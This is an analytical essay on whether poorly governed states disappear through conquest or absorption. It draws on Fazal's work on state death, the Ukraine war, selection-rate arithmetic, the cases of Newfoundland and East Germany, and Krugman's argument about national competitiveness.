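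African governments accepted this bargain openly. The Organisation of African Unity resolved in 1964 to respect the borders that existed at independence. Fazal quotes Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2022: "We agreed that we would settle for the borders that we inherited". Eritrea and South Sudan have since left Ethiopia and Sudan, but both parent states still exist.

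Fazal cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who found that the norm against conquest contributed to very long civil wars. A government that could no longer weaken a neighbour by taking its land might instead prolong the neighbour's civil war by supporting one side, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. The neighbour then became poorer and worse governed, but it survived as a state.

Haiti is an extreme case of a state that survives although its institutions have lost most of their power at home. Marginal Revolution's *Which countries won't exist in the 22nd century?* (2025), by the economist Tyler Cowen, notes that Haiti had been without elected officials of any kind since 2023 and that gangs controlled most of the capital by mid-2025. In an age of conquest, a stronger neighbour might have annexed such a country. The Dominican Republic, which shares the island, has been building a border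 wall instead. If it took Haiti over, it would have to police and feed more than 11 million people, so Haiti's poverty may protect its independence.

### Ukraine and the threats of late 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most serious attempt to end a recognised state since Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Vladimir Putin had denied for years that Ukraine was a real country. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an essay extract published by RealClearWorld, Fazal calls the invasion an outlier because it aimed at a whole country, and warns that other governments may be tempted to imitate Russia if it keeps part of Ukraine, especially if other states recognise the transfer. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, told a conference in New York that a peace agreement that ignored Ukraine's territorial integrity would set a dangerous precedent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's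 *Peace agreement on Ukraine should respect its territorial integrity*. He admitted that the world lacks institutions that could make states obey international law.

By late 2026 Ukraine had survived almost five years of war. On 26 November the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt wrote in *There is only one thing to talk about with Russia* (Bildt, 2026) that there was still no ceasefire. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators had met again that month. *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (Lippold, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Russia demanded all of the Donbas region, including land its army had not taken, and that NATO withdraw to the positions it held in 1997.

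Ukraine would survive as a smaller state if it lost the Donbas but kept an independent government. Its freedom to choose allies is more relevant to Fazal's definition of state death. Bildt cites a 1999 European security document that affirms each state's right to choose its alliances. A peace that gave Russia a lasting veto over Ukraine's alliances would take away part of Ukraine's control over its foreign policy without changing its borders.

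Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine provides little support for the idea that aggressors target inefficient states. Ukraine was poorer than most of Europe and had serious corruption, but the same was true of Moldova, which Russia did not invade that year. Ukraine's border with Russia and its lack of allies that would fight for it seem to explain the invasion better. Finland and Sweden were among the best-governed countries in the world, but they also decided they needed such allies and joined NATO after the invasion.

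The United States, which did most to establish the norm against conquest, has also made threats. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that United Nations members overwhelmingly rejected Russia's annexations, but that Donald Trump's statements about acquiring Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal weakened confidence in American opposition to conquest. The article quotes Fazal's fear that the norm could suffer a "death of a thousand cuts". According to the summary of her 2007 book, violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Conquest might therefore return, but nothing in the record suggests that it would mainly affect inefficient states.

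### How fast could elimination work?

Suppose, though, that it did. A simple calculation shows how long it would take for well-run states to replace badly run ones.

Let W be the number of well-run states and B the number of badly run ones. Each year a share w of the well-run states dies and a share b of the badly run ones. After a year, W(1 − w) and B(1 − b) are left. Copies of the survivors then fill the empty places, in proportion to how many survivors there are of each type, so this refilling doesn't change the ratio between them. The ratio W/B, which statisticians call the odds of the better type, therefore grows each year by a factor of (1 − w)/(1 − b). In logarithms:

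yearly change in log(W/B) = log(1 − w) − log(1 − b) ≈ b − w

When both death rates are small, the log-odds of the better type rise each year by roughly the difference between the two rates.

For well-run states to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the total, the ratio of well-run to badly run states must rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the change takes roughly 4.39 years divided by the gap in annual death rates. The table assumes that only badly run units die, which is the most favourable case for selection.

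| Yearly death rate of badly run units | What it corresponds to | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10% | Sharman's order of magnitude for firms | 42 |
| 0.5% | All state deaths before 1945 | 880 |
| 0.1% | Sharman's ceiling for states | 4,400 |

Sharman's ceiling fits the counts of dead states reasonably well. The world had an average of about 65 states in the 130 years before 1945 and perhaps 130 in the next 55 years, for a total of about 15,600 state-years. Fifteen permanent conquests in that time give a death rate of about 0.1 per cent a year.

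Kinstler describes a Cambridge data set, the Mortality of States Index, that covers the deaths of states from Egypt's First Dynasty, around 3100 BC, to 2021. At Sharman's rate of one such change every 4,400 years, about one would occur in that whole period.

Real selection would be slower than the table suggests, because well-run states die too. If 0.5 per cent of badly run states and 0.4 per cent of well-run ones died each year, the gap would be only 0.1 percentage points, and the change would again take about 4,400 years, although far more states would be dying. Fazal's findings on buffer states suggest that the gap is small compared with the overall death rate, since geography endangers well-run and badly run states alike.

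The assumption about replacement is also generous. Most new states since 1945 came from the break-up of empires, and nobody chose their institutions by identifying the most efficient surviving state and copying it. Even if a well-run state replaced every dead one, with a death rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the share of badly run states would take about 2,200 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent.

Over such periods, what counts as "well run" would change. An administration that suited a kingdom of peasants and cavalry would have been little use to an industrial country a few centuries later. Elimination this slow could never keep up with the changes in technology that decide which institutions work.

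The calculation gives every state equal weight, so it could miss the effect of a few efficient states conquering most of the world's people. Good government could then spread widely while the number of states hardly changed. European empires took over much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century, including many polities that the standard lists leave out. But most of those empires broke up within a few decades of 1945, and the number of states roughly tripled.

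### Do states learn instead of dying?

Defenders of the competitive view can answer that states can learn from another state's defeat even if it survives. One conquest may also frighten ten neighbours into reform, in which case the death rate greatly understates the pressure to reform. Japan's leaders watched Britain defeat China in the Opium War of 1839–42. After 1868 Japan built a conscript army, a modern tax system and national schools, largely on western models, and it never became a colony.

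If 5 per cent of badly run states adopted better institutions each year and no state died, the share of badly run states would fall from 90 to 10 per cent in about 43 years, about as fast as among Sharman's firms.

Sharman doubts that states can tell which institutions make others successful. Wars between any two countries are rare, each differs from the last, and many things affect who wins, so a government has few cases to learn from and can easily draw the wrong lesson. When Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1870–71, observers could credit the general staff, conscription, the railways, steel artillery or French mistakes. Japan had been training its army with French advisers but turned to German ones in the 1880s, and Chile hired a German officer to reform its army in 1885. Some of what these armies copied was probably useful, but some of it, such as the Prussian-style helmets Chilean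 soldiers still wear on parade, was not the reason France lost.

New states also still copy others to be accepted, as they did in early modern Europe. If a country sets up a statistics office mainly because lenders expect one, its institutions become more like those of other countries but not necessarily more efficient.

Sharman tests both mechanisms on micro-states, the smallest countries. Their number has grown, although military competition should remove them first because they cannot defend themselves and no reform would enable them to. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and still exists. San Marino, which Italy surrounds, survived the wars of Italian unification that ended the much larger Kingdom of the Two Sicilies. Decolonisation then added many small island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

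Micro-states are strong evidence against the claim that states today must become effective competitors or disappear. They are weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, because most of them appeared after 1945, when conquest was already rare. San Marino and Liechtenstein are older, but they are lucky exceptions, since hundreds of other small German and Italian territories did not survive.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, is an especially hard case for that claim. In the 1970s phosphate exports made it one of the world's richest countries per person. Its governments lost most of the money in bad investments, and by the early 2000s the state was close to bankruptcy. It had no army, hardly any phosphate left and very little to offer a rival. It found new income by housing asylum seekers for Australia, and it remained independent. States often survive economic failure, but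 Newfoundland and East Germany, whose economies failed in different circumstances, joined larger neighbours.

Tuvalu, another Pacific micro-state, has about 10,000 people and may lose much of its land to the rising sea. In a treaty signed in 2023, Australia promised to defend Tuvalu and admit some of its citizens each year, and Tuvalu agreed not to make security arrangements with other countries without Australia's consent. Fazal counts a state as alive only while it controls its own foreign policy, and Tuvalu gave up some of that control. In return, Australia also recognised that Tuvalu will remain a state however much land it loses to the sea.

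## Newfoundland and East Germany: absorption after economic failure

Newfoundland and East Germany are the modern cases that look most like a state going out of business. Newfoundland, a self-governing British dominion off the east coast of Canada, handed its government to London in 1934 and became a Canadian province in 1949. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. Both had serious economic trouble, and no foreign army conquered either.

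### How Newfoundland ran out of money

In 1933 Newfoundland had about 280,000 people, most of whom lived by fishing in some 1,300 small settlements along the coast. About three-quarters of the government's revenue came from customs duties, so when the Depression cut the fishermen's earnings and they bought fewer imports, revenue fell. Interest on the public debt kept rising. The shares below come from the accounts in the *Amulree Report* (1933) of the Newfoundland Royal Commission, chaired by Lord Amulree.

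| Year | Revenue | Debt charges | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1919–20 | $10.6m | $2.1m | 20% |
| 1929–30 | $11.6m | $4.2m | 36% |
| 1931–32 | $7.9m | $4.7m | 60% |
| 1932–33 | $8.1m | $5.1m | 63% |

The total debt was just under $101 million. The commissioners blamed it mainly on "persistent extravagance" by the governments of the 1920s, but their own figures suggest that it had other large causes. Newfoundland had borrowed $13 million to fight in the First World War and another $13 million to pay the interest on that, which together made up about a quarter of the debt. It had also borrowed $39.5 million for a railway that had probably never covered its costs.

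After 1930, the fall in revenue also did more damage than new borrowing. If revenue had stayed at its 1929–30 level, the debt charges of 1932–33 would have taken 44 per cent of it. But the commissioners argued, reasonably, that governments had inflated revenue in the 1920s by spending borrowed money, some of which people then spent on taxed imports. Even so, according to Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *The Newfoundland Royal Commission, 1933 (The Amulree Commission)*, most modern scholars think Amulree's diagnosis was wrong and gave far too little weight to the war and the Depression.

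Newfoundlanders voted out their government before they gave up self-government. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Amulree commission report (1933)* describes how Canadian banks lent more money on harsh terms and how a riot at the legislature in April 1932 helped bring down the government. At the election in June, the governing Liberals fell from 28 seats to 2. The new prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, continued his predecessor's severe cuts. Over two years, civil servants lost at least a quarter of their pay, and the education grant fell by half. The deficit was still about 40 per cent of revenue, because the new government had inherited the old debt.

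In November 1932 Alderdice told London that he would reduce the interest paid to bondholders without asking them. Britain and Canada feared that this would damage the credit of Canada and the other dominions, so they helped pay the interest while a royal commission studied the island's future. The Newfoundland Legislature (1933) later heard that only their help had prevented defaults in December 1932 and June 1933.

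### Why Newfoundland gave up self-government

The commissioners considered union with Canada, the obvious country to take Newfoundland over. Newfoundland's voters had rejected union in 1869. Talks in 1895 failed because Canada would not take on all the island's debt, and its best offer was about $5 million short. By 1933 Newfoundland used the Canadian dollar and Canadian banks, but shopkeepers feared competition from Canadian department stores and fishermen feared direct taxes. The commissioners reported that people would rather be poor in their own home than "play the part of Cinderella in the Canadian mansion". Canada's prime minister, R. B. Bennett, did not want union either. The Depression had already led the Canadian government to drop talks about buying Labrador, Newfoundland's mainland territory.

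That left Britain, where officials drew up a plan while Amulree was still across the Atlantic and expected him to recommend it. Britain would guarantee new bonds at a lower interest rate, and bondholders would accept them in place of the old ones. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage calls this "essentially a disguised default". In return, Newfoundland would suspend its legislature. A governor and six appointed commissioners, three from Newfoundland and three from Britain, would make the laws and run the departments under the supervision of a minister in London. Self-government would return once the island could support itself and its people asked for it.

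The legislature asked for this arrangement in November 1933, and the Commission of Government took office in February 1934. Gene Long points out that Newfoundlanders did not vote on the change and had no vote under the new system. Many still welcomed it. Most of the witnesses who spoke privately to the royal commission had wanted a rest from party politics.

Bankruptcy didn't make this outcome inevitable. Bolivia, Peru, Chile and Brazil all defaulted on foreign debts in 1931 and remained independent. Greece kept its elected parliament under its creditors' supervision in the 2010s. Newfoundland was different because its rescuer, Britain, also headed the empire it belonged to and could offer money in exchange for control of its government. The royal commission also dismissed open default, a decision later critics have called short-sighted.

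### Was Newfoundland a state?

Newfoundland's legal position makes it hard to say when, or even whether, it died as a state. At an imperial conference in 1926, Britain recognised the dominions, including Newfoundland, as autonomous and equal to itself. But Newfoundland never had its own seat in the League of Nations and left most of its diplomacy to London. It was too small to qualify for Fazal's list without a League seat, so it would not count among her state deaths, although it resembles a bankrupt firm more closely than almost any country that does.

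The question mattered again in 1984, when the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide who controlled the seabed minerals off Newfoundland, including oil. The province argued that it had been sovereign and had brought its rights into Canada. The court ruled against the province, holding that the 1933 legislation had in effect transferred Newfoundland's sovereignty to Britain. Some legal scholars think the court was wrong.

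If we treat the Dominion of Newfoundland as a state, it lost its independence when Britain took control in 1934, not when Canada absorbed it in 1949. Newfoundland's finances explain the loss of self-government fairly well, but they can't by themselves explain the union with Canada fifteen years later.

### Joining Canada in better times

By 1949 Newfoundland was no longer close to bankruptcy. American, British and Canadian spending on military bases had brought full employment during the Second World War, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Newfoundland and Labrador and Confederation* puts the government's surplus in 1949 at $40 million. The article's claim that Newfoundland had cleared its debts is doubtful. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1947), the island still owed £19.1 million and $5 million in March 1946. Its whole debt in 1933 had been worth £20.7 million. Most of the remaining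 debt now carried 3 per cent interest instead of nearly 5, and the economy could support it.

Voters elected a 45-member National Convention in June 1946 to discuss the island's future (Baker and Neary, *Negotiating Final Terms of Union with Canada*). The Convention voted 29 to 16 against putting union with Canada on the ballot, but the British government overruled it.

Three options therefore went to a referendum on 3 June 1948. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *The 1948 Referendums* gives the results:

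- Self-government won 69,400 votes, or 44.6 per cent.
- Union with Canada won 64,066, or 41.1 per cent.
- The appointed Commission won 22,311, or 14.3 per cent.

The Commission was no longer an option in the runoff on 22 July. Compared with the first vote, union gained about 14,000 votes and self-government only about 2,000, so union won by 52.3 to 47.7 per cent. If about 3,500 union voters had switched sides, Newfoundland would have become self-governing again. The Avalon Peninsula, which includes the capital, voted two to one for self-government, while the rest of the country voted 70 per cent for union. Religion also mattered. Most districts with a Catholic majority supported self-government, and before the runoff the unionists courted Protestants by attacking the Catholic Church's role in the campaign.

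The earlier economic failure still influenced the vote. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *Why did Confederation Win?* explains that many people associated self-government with poverty and political scandal, and saw union as a way to keep their wartime standard of living. But it also credits Joseph Smallwood's well-organised campaign, his opponents' poor one, and British and Canadian officials who had decided union was the best solution. Canada was motivated partly by some Canadians' fear that the United States, which had large bases on the island, might one day take it over.

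The *Terms of Union of Newfoundland with Canada* revived the constitution that Newfoundland had suspended in 1934, but as the constitution of a Canadian province. This restored Newfoundland's legislature without making it a separate country again.

### East Germany before the collapse

Estimates for the late 1980s put East Germany's output per worker at roughly a third to a little over half of the West German level. The range is wide because planners set East German prices, and many of the country's goods would have sold poorly in an open market.

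At the end of October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the State Planning Commission, told the ruling party's leaders that East Germany's productivity was 40 per cent below West Germany's and that its debt to western countries was 49 billion valuta marks, an accounting unit worth about one West German mark. He warned that the government would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent in 1990 to stop the debt growing, and that this would make the country ungovernable.

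The debt was smaller than Schürer thought. His calculation left out reserves controlled by a secretive trading organisation, and West Germany's central bank later put the net figure at about 20 billion. East Germany also never missed a payment. Poland had been unable to service its foreign debt fully since 1981 and owed around $40 billion by 1989, yet it remained a state after communist rule ended. Debt alone can't explain why East Germany disappeared.

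East Germany depended on the Soviet Union for its survival. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising there in 1953, and more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in the country in 1989. Soviet economic support weakened in the early 1980s, when Moscow reduced its deliveries of cheap oil. Mikhail Gorbachev later made it clear that Soviet troops would not prop up unpopular governments in eastern Europe. When protests grew in October 1989, the Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

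### How leaving and protest reinforced each other

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. He mostly treated the two as alternatives, because if the most dissatisfied people can leave easily, fewer stay to demand improvements. That fits much of East Germany's history. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, and West Germany later paid for the release of many political prisoners, who might otherwise have continued to oppose the regime at home.

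Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, argues that mass flight ("exit") and growing demonstrations ("voice") together brought down the East German regime in 1989. He credits the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack with pointing out that these events contradicted his model, insofar as it treated leaving and protest as working against each other.

Hungary began to dismantle its border fence with Austria in May 1989 and on 11 September let East Germans leave for the West. Tens of thousands went within weeks. Those who stayed noticed their absence in workplaces, hospitals and families, and it gave them both a grievance and some leverage. On 3 October the East German government closed the border with Czechoslovakia, another escape route, which trapped and angered people who had planned to leave quietly.

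In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Leipzig activists told Hirschman in 1992 that the second slogan could mean "You won't get rid of us", though it may sound loyal. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the police did not stop them. The party leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

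Leaving could itself be a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. The thousands of East Germans who camped at the West German embassy in Prague in September 1989 were trying to leave, but they also embarrassed their government on international television.

*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) also explains the revolution by how exit and voice affected collective action. The collapse surprised many specialists, even though they knew that the economy lagged behind West Germany's. Economic weakness was evidently a poor guide to whether or when the regime would fall.

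### From a new government to no state

Poland and Hungary also replaced one-party rule with elections, and both remained countries. Unlike them, East Germany was the smaller and poorer part of a divided nation. Otto Reinhold, a leading theorist in the ruling party, asked in August 1989 what reason a capitalist East Germany would have to exist beside a capitalist West Germany. Market reforms could have made the economy more efficient while removing the main justification for a separate state.

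West Germany also made leaving unusually easy, since it treated East Germans as its own citizens. About 344,000 people moved west in 1989, roughly 2 per cent of East Germany's population, and in January 1990 some 2,000 a day were still leaving. Demonstrators warned that they would move west too unless East Germany got the West German mark. The migration also put pressure on West Germany, which had to house the new arrivals, and in February its chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered a currency union.

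On 18 March 1990 East Germans voted in their first free parliamentary election, with a turnout of 93 per cent. The Alliance for Germany, backed by Kohl, promised rapid unification and won 48 per cent. The Social Democrats, who wanted a more gradual unification, won 22 per cent. The renamed communist party won 16 per cent, and Alliance 90, which included several of the groups that had led the protests, won only 3 per cent. The West German mark replaced the East German currency on 1 July. In August the East German parliament voted 294 to 62 to join the Federal Republic, and the state ceased to exist on 3 October.

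The Soviet Union could still have obstructed unification. Gorbachev accepted in July 1990 that a united Germany could belong to NATO, and West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops and to provide an interest-free loan. West Germany therefore had to compensate the Soviet Union as well as take on East Germany's economy.

### Communist states that met other fates

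Other communist states performed as badly as East Germany, or worse, but did not join a neighbour. The table compares their circumstances with those of East Germany and Newfoundland, which did.

| Country | Willing absorber | Shared national identity | Outside protector | Could people leave or vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland, 1948–49 | Canada | Partial | Britain favoured union | Both | Absorbed |
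| East Germany, 1989–90 | West Germany | Strong | Lost Soviet support | Both | Absorbed |
| North Korea, 1990s | South Korea was wary | Strong | Lost Soviet aid, kept Chinese support | Hardly at all | State and regime survived |
| Cuba, 1990s | None | None with a possible absorber | Lost Soviet aid | Some could leave | State and regime survived |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | None | Many national identities | Never had one | Could vote in the republics | Broke up |
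| China, from 1978 | None large enough | Shared with Taiwan | Did not need one | Hardly at all | Changed policy, kept its regime |
| Vietnam, from 1986 | None | No rival Vietnamese state left | Lost Soviet aid by 1991 | Some could leave | Changed policy, kept its regime |

North Korea, the most telling comparison, was far poorer than East Germany, and a famine in the 1990s killed several hundred thousand people by most estimates. It also had a rich neighbour that shared its language and nationality. But China continued to support it, and North Korea's borders stayed largely closed. Only about 34,000 North Koreans reached South Korea in the three decades after the famine began, a tenth of the number who left East Germany in 1989 alone. South Korea had also seen how much unification cost West Germany, and in 1998 President Kim Dae-jung promised not to absorb the North.

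Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after Soviet aid ended. In August 1994, after a riot in Havana, the government began letting people leave by sea, and about 35,000 set out for the United States. The departures seem to have reduced the pressure on the regime, as Hirschman's original theory would predict. Their effect may have differed from that in East Germany because Cubans who stayed could not expect the United States to take over their country and pay their pensions.

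Economic decline and voting merged East Germany into a larger state, but a similar combination split the Soviet Union into fifteen smaller ones. The Soviet Union had no larger state to join, and its people did not share one national identity. When its economy and central government failed, its republics already had their own borders, parliaments and leaders. More than 90 per cent of voters in Ukraine chose independence on 1 December 1991, and the union had dissolved by the end of the month.

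China and Vietnam became more efficient while keeping their states and regimes. China's leaders began to allow family farming and private business after 1978. Vietnam began market reforms in 1986, when inflation was several hundred per cent a year. Neither ruling party had to fear, as East Germany's did, that a market economy would make its state pointless. North Vietnam had conquered the capitalist South in 1975, and Taiwan was too small to absorb mainland China.

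### How much two cases can support

These comparisons suggest that poverty leads to absorption only when another state is willing to pay for it, people feel they could belong to that state, no outside protector blocks the merger, and the population can leave or vote. But with so few countries, almost any list of conditions drawn up afterwards would fit. Newfoundland fits these conditions less well than East Germany does. Its people were divided over whether they belonged with Canada. Britain, its protector, encouraged the union instead of abandoning the island.

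Countries outside the original comparison provide a better test. South Yemen, a Marxist state that had relied on Soviet aid, merged with North Yemen in May 1990. The two shared a national identity, and the loss of Soviet support contributed to the merger. But North Yemen was also poor, and the two countries' leaders agreed to merge before their people could vote on it. Southern leaders tried to secede in 1994 and lost a civil war. A merger after economic failure can therefore happen without a rich absorbing country or a prior vote, and it doesn't necessarily put the territory under a better government.

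Moldova is an exception to the list in the opposite direction, because it has remained independent despite conditions that seem to favour absorption. It is one of Europe's poorest countries, most of its people share a language with richer Romania, and Romanian politicians have often favoured union. Moldova holds competitive elections, and hundreds of thousands of its people have Romanian passports. Yet opinion polls have usually found that fewer than half of Moldovans favour union. The passports may even have helped to preserve the state, because they let people work in the European Union without Moldova joining Romania.

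Absorption also adds very little to the rate at which states disappear. Even if Newfoundland, East Germany and South Yemen all died of economic failure, they account for three deaths in the roughly 15,600 state-years between 1816 and 2000, or about one for every 5,000 years that a state existed.

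## What countries compete for when conquest is rare

Few badly run countries now disappear, but politicians still talk about economic competition as if their countries' survival depended on it. In June 1993 Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, told European leaders that unemployment was high because Europe had become uncompetitive with the United States and Japan. President Bill Clinton compared each nation to "a big corporation competing in the global marketplace".

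### Krugman's test

Krugman (1994) argued in *Competitiveness* that countries are unlike corporations because a company that can't pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders closes, while countries "do not go out of business".

A trade surplus doesn't measure a country's success the way profit measures a company's. Mexico ran large surpluses during its debt crisis in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it and it had to earn the interest on its debts. After 1990 investors regained confidence, money flowed in, and Mexico began to run deficits.

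Krugman accepted that foreign competition could, in principle, make a country poorer. If a country can sell its exports only by continually cutting their prices, the same exports pay for fewer imports, so its purchasing power grows more slowly than its output. The US Commerce Department published figures for both. Real gross national product (GNP) measures output, and "command GNP" measures purchasing power by valuing exports by the imports they can pay for.

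| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour | Yearly growth in US purchasing power per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

After 1973, purchasing power grew 0.08 percentage points a year more slowly than output, a total gap of less than 1.5 per cent over seventeen years. The slowdown in American productivity accounts for about nine-tenths of the slowdown in purchasing power. Similar calculations for Europe and Japan gave similar results.

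Foreign competition matters less to a country than to a company because a country's own residents buy most of what it produces. The United States exported only about 10 per cent of its output, while General Motors sold almost nothing to its own workers. Countries can also gain from each other's growth. A richer Japan buys more American goods and sells Americans better ones, whereas Coca-Cola gains little when Pepsi does well.

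Krugman found that many writers on competitiveness had not checked their own figures. The economist Lester Thurow, for example, blamed trade deficits for much of a 6 per cent fall in American real wages. He estimated that the deficits had moved a million workers out of manufacturing, which paid 30 per cent more than services. But more than 100 million Americans had jobs, so on Thurow's figures this shift would have lowered the average wage by less than 0.3 per cent.

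The comparison of output with purchasing power takes productivity as given, which is an important weakness. If foreign competition slowed American productivity growth, both columns in the table would fall together and the gap would stay small.

### Can success abroad slow growth at home?

Howes and Singh (1999), in *National competitiveness, dynamics of adjustment, and long term economic growth*, argue that a country's productivity relative to others can affect its later growth. They accept that countries don't go bankrupt. But when a country's companies fall behind in technology, they lose sales and profits, so they invest less. With older machines and fewer new products, they fall further behind.

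Howes and Singh's main example is Britain, whose share of world manufacturing exports fell from over 25 per cent in 1950 to about 9 per cent in 1990, while Germany's rose from 7 to 20 per cent. British costs fell relative to other countries' in the 1960s and 1970s, so high prices can't explain the loss. Howes and Singh blame quality, design and technology.

These figures show that Britain declined relative to its rivals, but they are weaker evidence that losing exports caused slow growth. Slow productivity growth could have caused the loss of exports instead. Germany and Japan were still recovering from the war in 1950, so Britain's share of exports was bound to fall. The British economy also grew faster after the war than ever before.

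The oil shock of 1973–74 is a better counterexample to Krugman. Higher oil prices cost Britain about 4 per cent of its output, but the total damage was much greater because workers and employers fought over who should bear the loss. Howes and Singh report that unemployment doubled, inflation quadrupled and Britain had to accept a rescue from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A change in world prices can therefore hurt a country more than a comparison of output and purchasing power suggests.

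Other critics pointed to industries where the world has room for only a few producers. *The New York Review of Books* cited Clinton persuading Saudi Arabia to order from Boeing rather than Airbus. Krugman, who had helped develop the theory in the 1980s, accepted in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate* (1996) that governments could sometimes gain by supporting such industries. But he thought the gains were small and that politicians would use the theory to justify ordinary protectionism. *The American Prospect* complained that he had misrepresented his opponents, especially Robert Reich, who opposed managed trade and thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its workers' skills. Reich had co-founded the magazine, but the complaint matters because he and Krugman held fairly similar views on that point.

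Hay (2012) argues in *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed. Hay thinks the real danger is the belief that a country can compete only by cutting costs.

Foreign countries can also serve as a standard of comparison. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Myth of a ‘Competitive’ Economic Policy*, Burton of the Council on Competitiveness defended the "international reference point" by citing the movements for better quality and lean manufacturing. American companies had learned much of this from Japan, which is an example of selection by copying. Voters may make similar comparisons when they judge a government.

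### Status and power

Krugman conceded that countries always compete for status and power, and that those that grow faster rise in political rank. This concession is important to anyone who worries about states losing influence. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, then after 35 years the slower one is about 40 per cent larger than it was, but only half the size of the other. Its people may be better off than ever while their government has less influence abroad. A much wider gap in growth, which AGI might cause, would have the same effect sooner.

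Japan shows how far a country's rank can fall without threatening its existence. In the mid-1990s it produced about 18 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and by the mid-2020s only about 4 per cent. A weaker yen and China's rise explain part of the fall. Japan remained rich, democratic and independent throughout.

Influence also changes more slowly than economic size. In 2025 China produced about 17 per cent of world output but had about 6 per cent of IMF votes. The United States had about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. Older powers can therefore keep some of their influence after losing the economic lead it came from.

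### Moving to a better-run country

Governments might also have to improve because people can leave. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people reveal how much they want to spend on local services, such as schools and parks, by choosing where to live. A town can't easily learn this by asking them, because each resident has a reason to understate what he wants and let others pay. Families who care about schools move to a town with high taxes and excellent schools, while others prefer one with low taxes and few services. A town with high taxes and bad schools loses residents to both kinds of town.

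Tiebout's model works perfectly only if people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Tiebout also assumed that nobody's job tied them to a place, as if everyone lived on dividends. He further assumed that one town's services don't affect its neighbours, and that each town tries to reach the size at which it can provide its services most cheaply.

These assumptions are roughly true of the suburbs of a large American city, but not of countries. The United Nations estimates that 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. In Gallup surveys, about 16 per cent of adults say they would like to move abroad permanently. Visa rules stop many of them, and language, family and professional licences keep others at home.

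People who do move are mostly looking for higher pay. *The Competition State*, Genschel and Seelkopf's survey of how economic competition has changed rich states, reports that differences in income drive migration, rather than differences in tax. Good government tends to raise incomes, so migration may still favour well-run countries. But a nurse who leaves Manila for Kuwait can earn more because Kuwait has oil, regardless of which country is better governed.

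Governments compete hardest for people with scarce skills. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to holders of American skilled-worker visas, and it reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. Low taxes can also attract the highest earners. A Danish scheme introduced in 1991 gave well-paid foreigners a low flat tax rate for three years. The economist Henrik Kleven and his colleagues found that it doubled the number of foreigners earning enough to qualify, relative to the number earning slightly less.

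Losing people harms a country, but it does not necessarily bring down the government. By 2024 almost 8 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, had left Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro was still president. Unlike East Germany, Venezuela had no richer state ready to absorb it.

### How countries compete for profits

A company can move its profits to another country more easily than a family can move there. Suppose a German drug company transfers a patent to its Irish subsidiary, and its German factory then pays the subsidiary for using it. The payments shift profits from Germany to Ireland, although no laboratory has moved. *Krugman Flat Wrong that Competitiveness is a Myth* (2011), a reply from the American think tank ITIF, emphasises that countries also compete for factories and research laboratories. It argues that companies compare countries' tax rates, skilled workers, infrastructure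 and immigration rules when deciding where to put them.

Corporate tax rates fell sharply as capital became more mobile. The figures below, from Genschel and Seelkopf, compare averages for 1985–89 and 2005–09.

| Country | Corporate tax rate | Total tax revenue as a share of output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ireland | 48% → 13% | 35.2% → 29.9% |
| Denmark | 50% → 26% | 48.2% → 49.2% |
| Germany | 60% → 35% | 36.1% → 36.0% |
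| United States | 44% → 39% | 26.1% → 26.6% |
| Average of 21 rich countries | 46% → 29% | 35.9% → 37.0% |

Governments also seem to react to one another. Their tax rates vary with those of their neighbours and of fellow members of groups such as the European Union. That alone doesn't prove competition, because a fashion for low taxes could have led neighbouring governments to cut at the same time. But a fashion should affect large and small countries alike, and Genschel and Seelkopf found that small countries ended up with the lowest rates. The correlation between a country's size and its tax rate rose from almost zero in the late 1980s to 0.6 twenty years later.

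A country's size affects how easily it can recover the revenue it loses by cutting its company tax rate. In an invented example, a small country taxes €10 billion of company profits at 30 per cent and collects €3 billion. If it halves the rate, it has to attract another €10 billion of profits to collect as much as before. A large country with €1,000 billion of profits would have to attract another €1,000 billion after making the same cut. The small country could get what it needs by attracting 1 per cent of the large one's profits, but the large country has no comparable supply of foreign profits to draw on.

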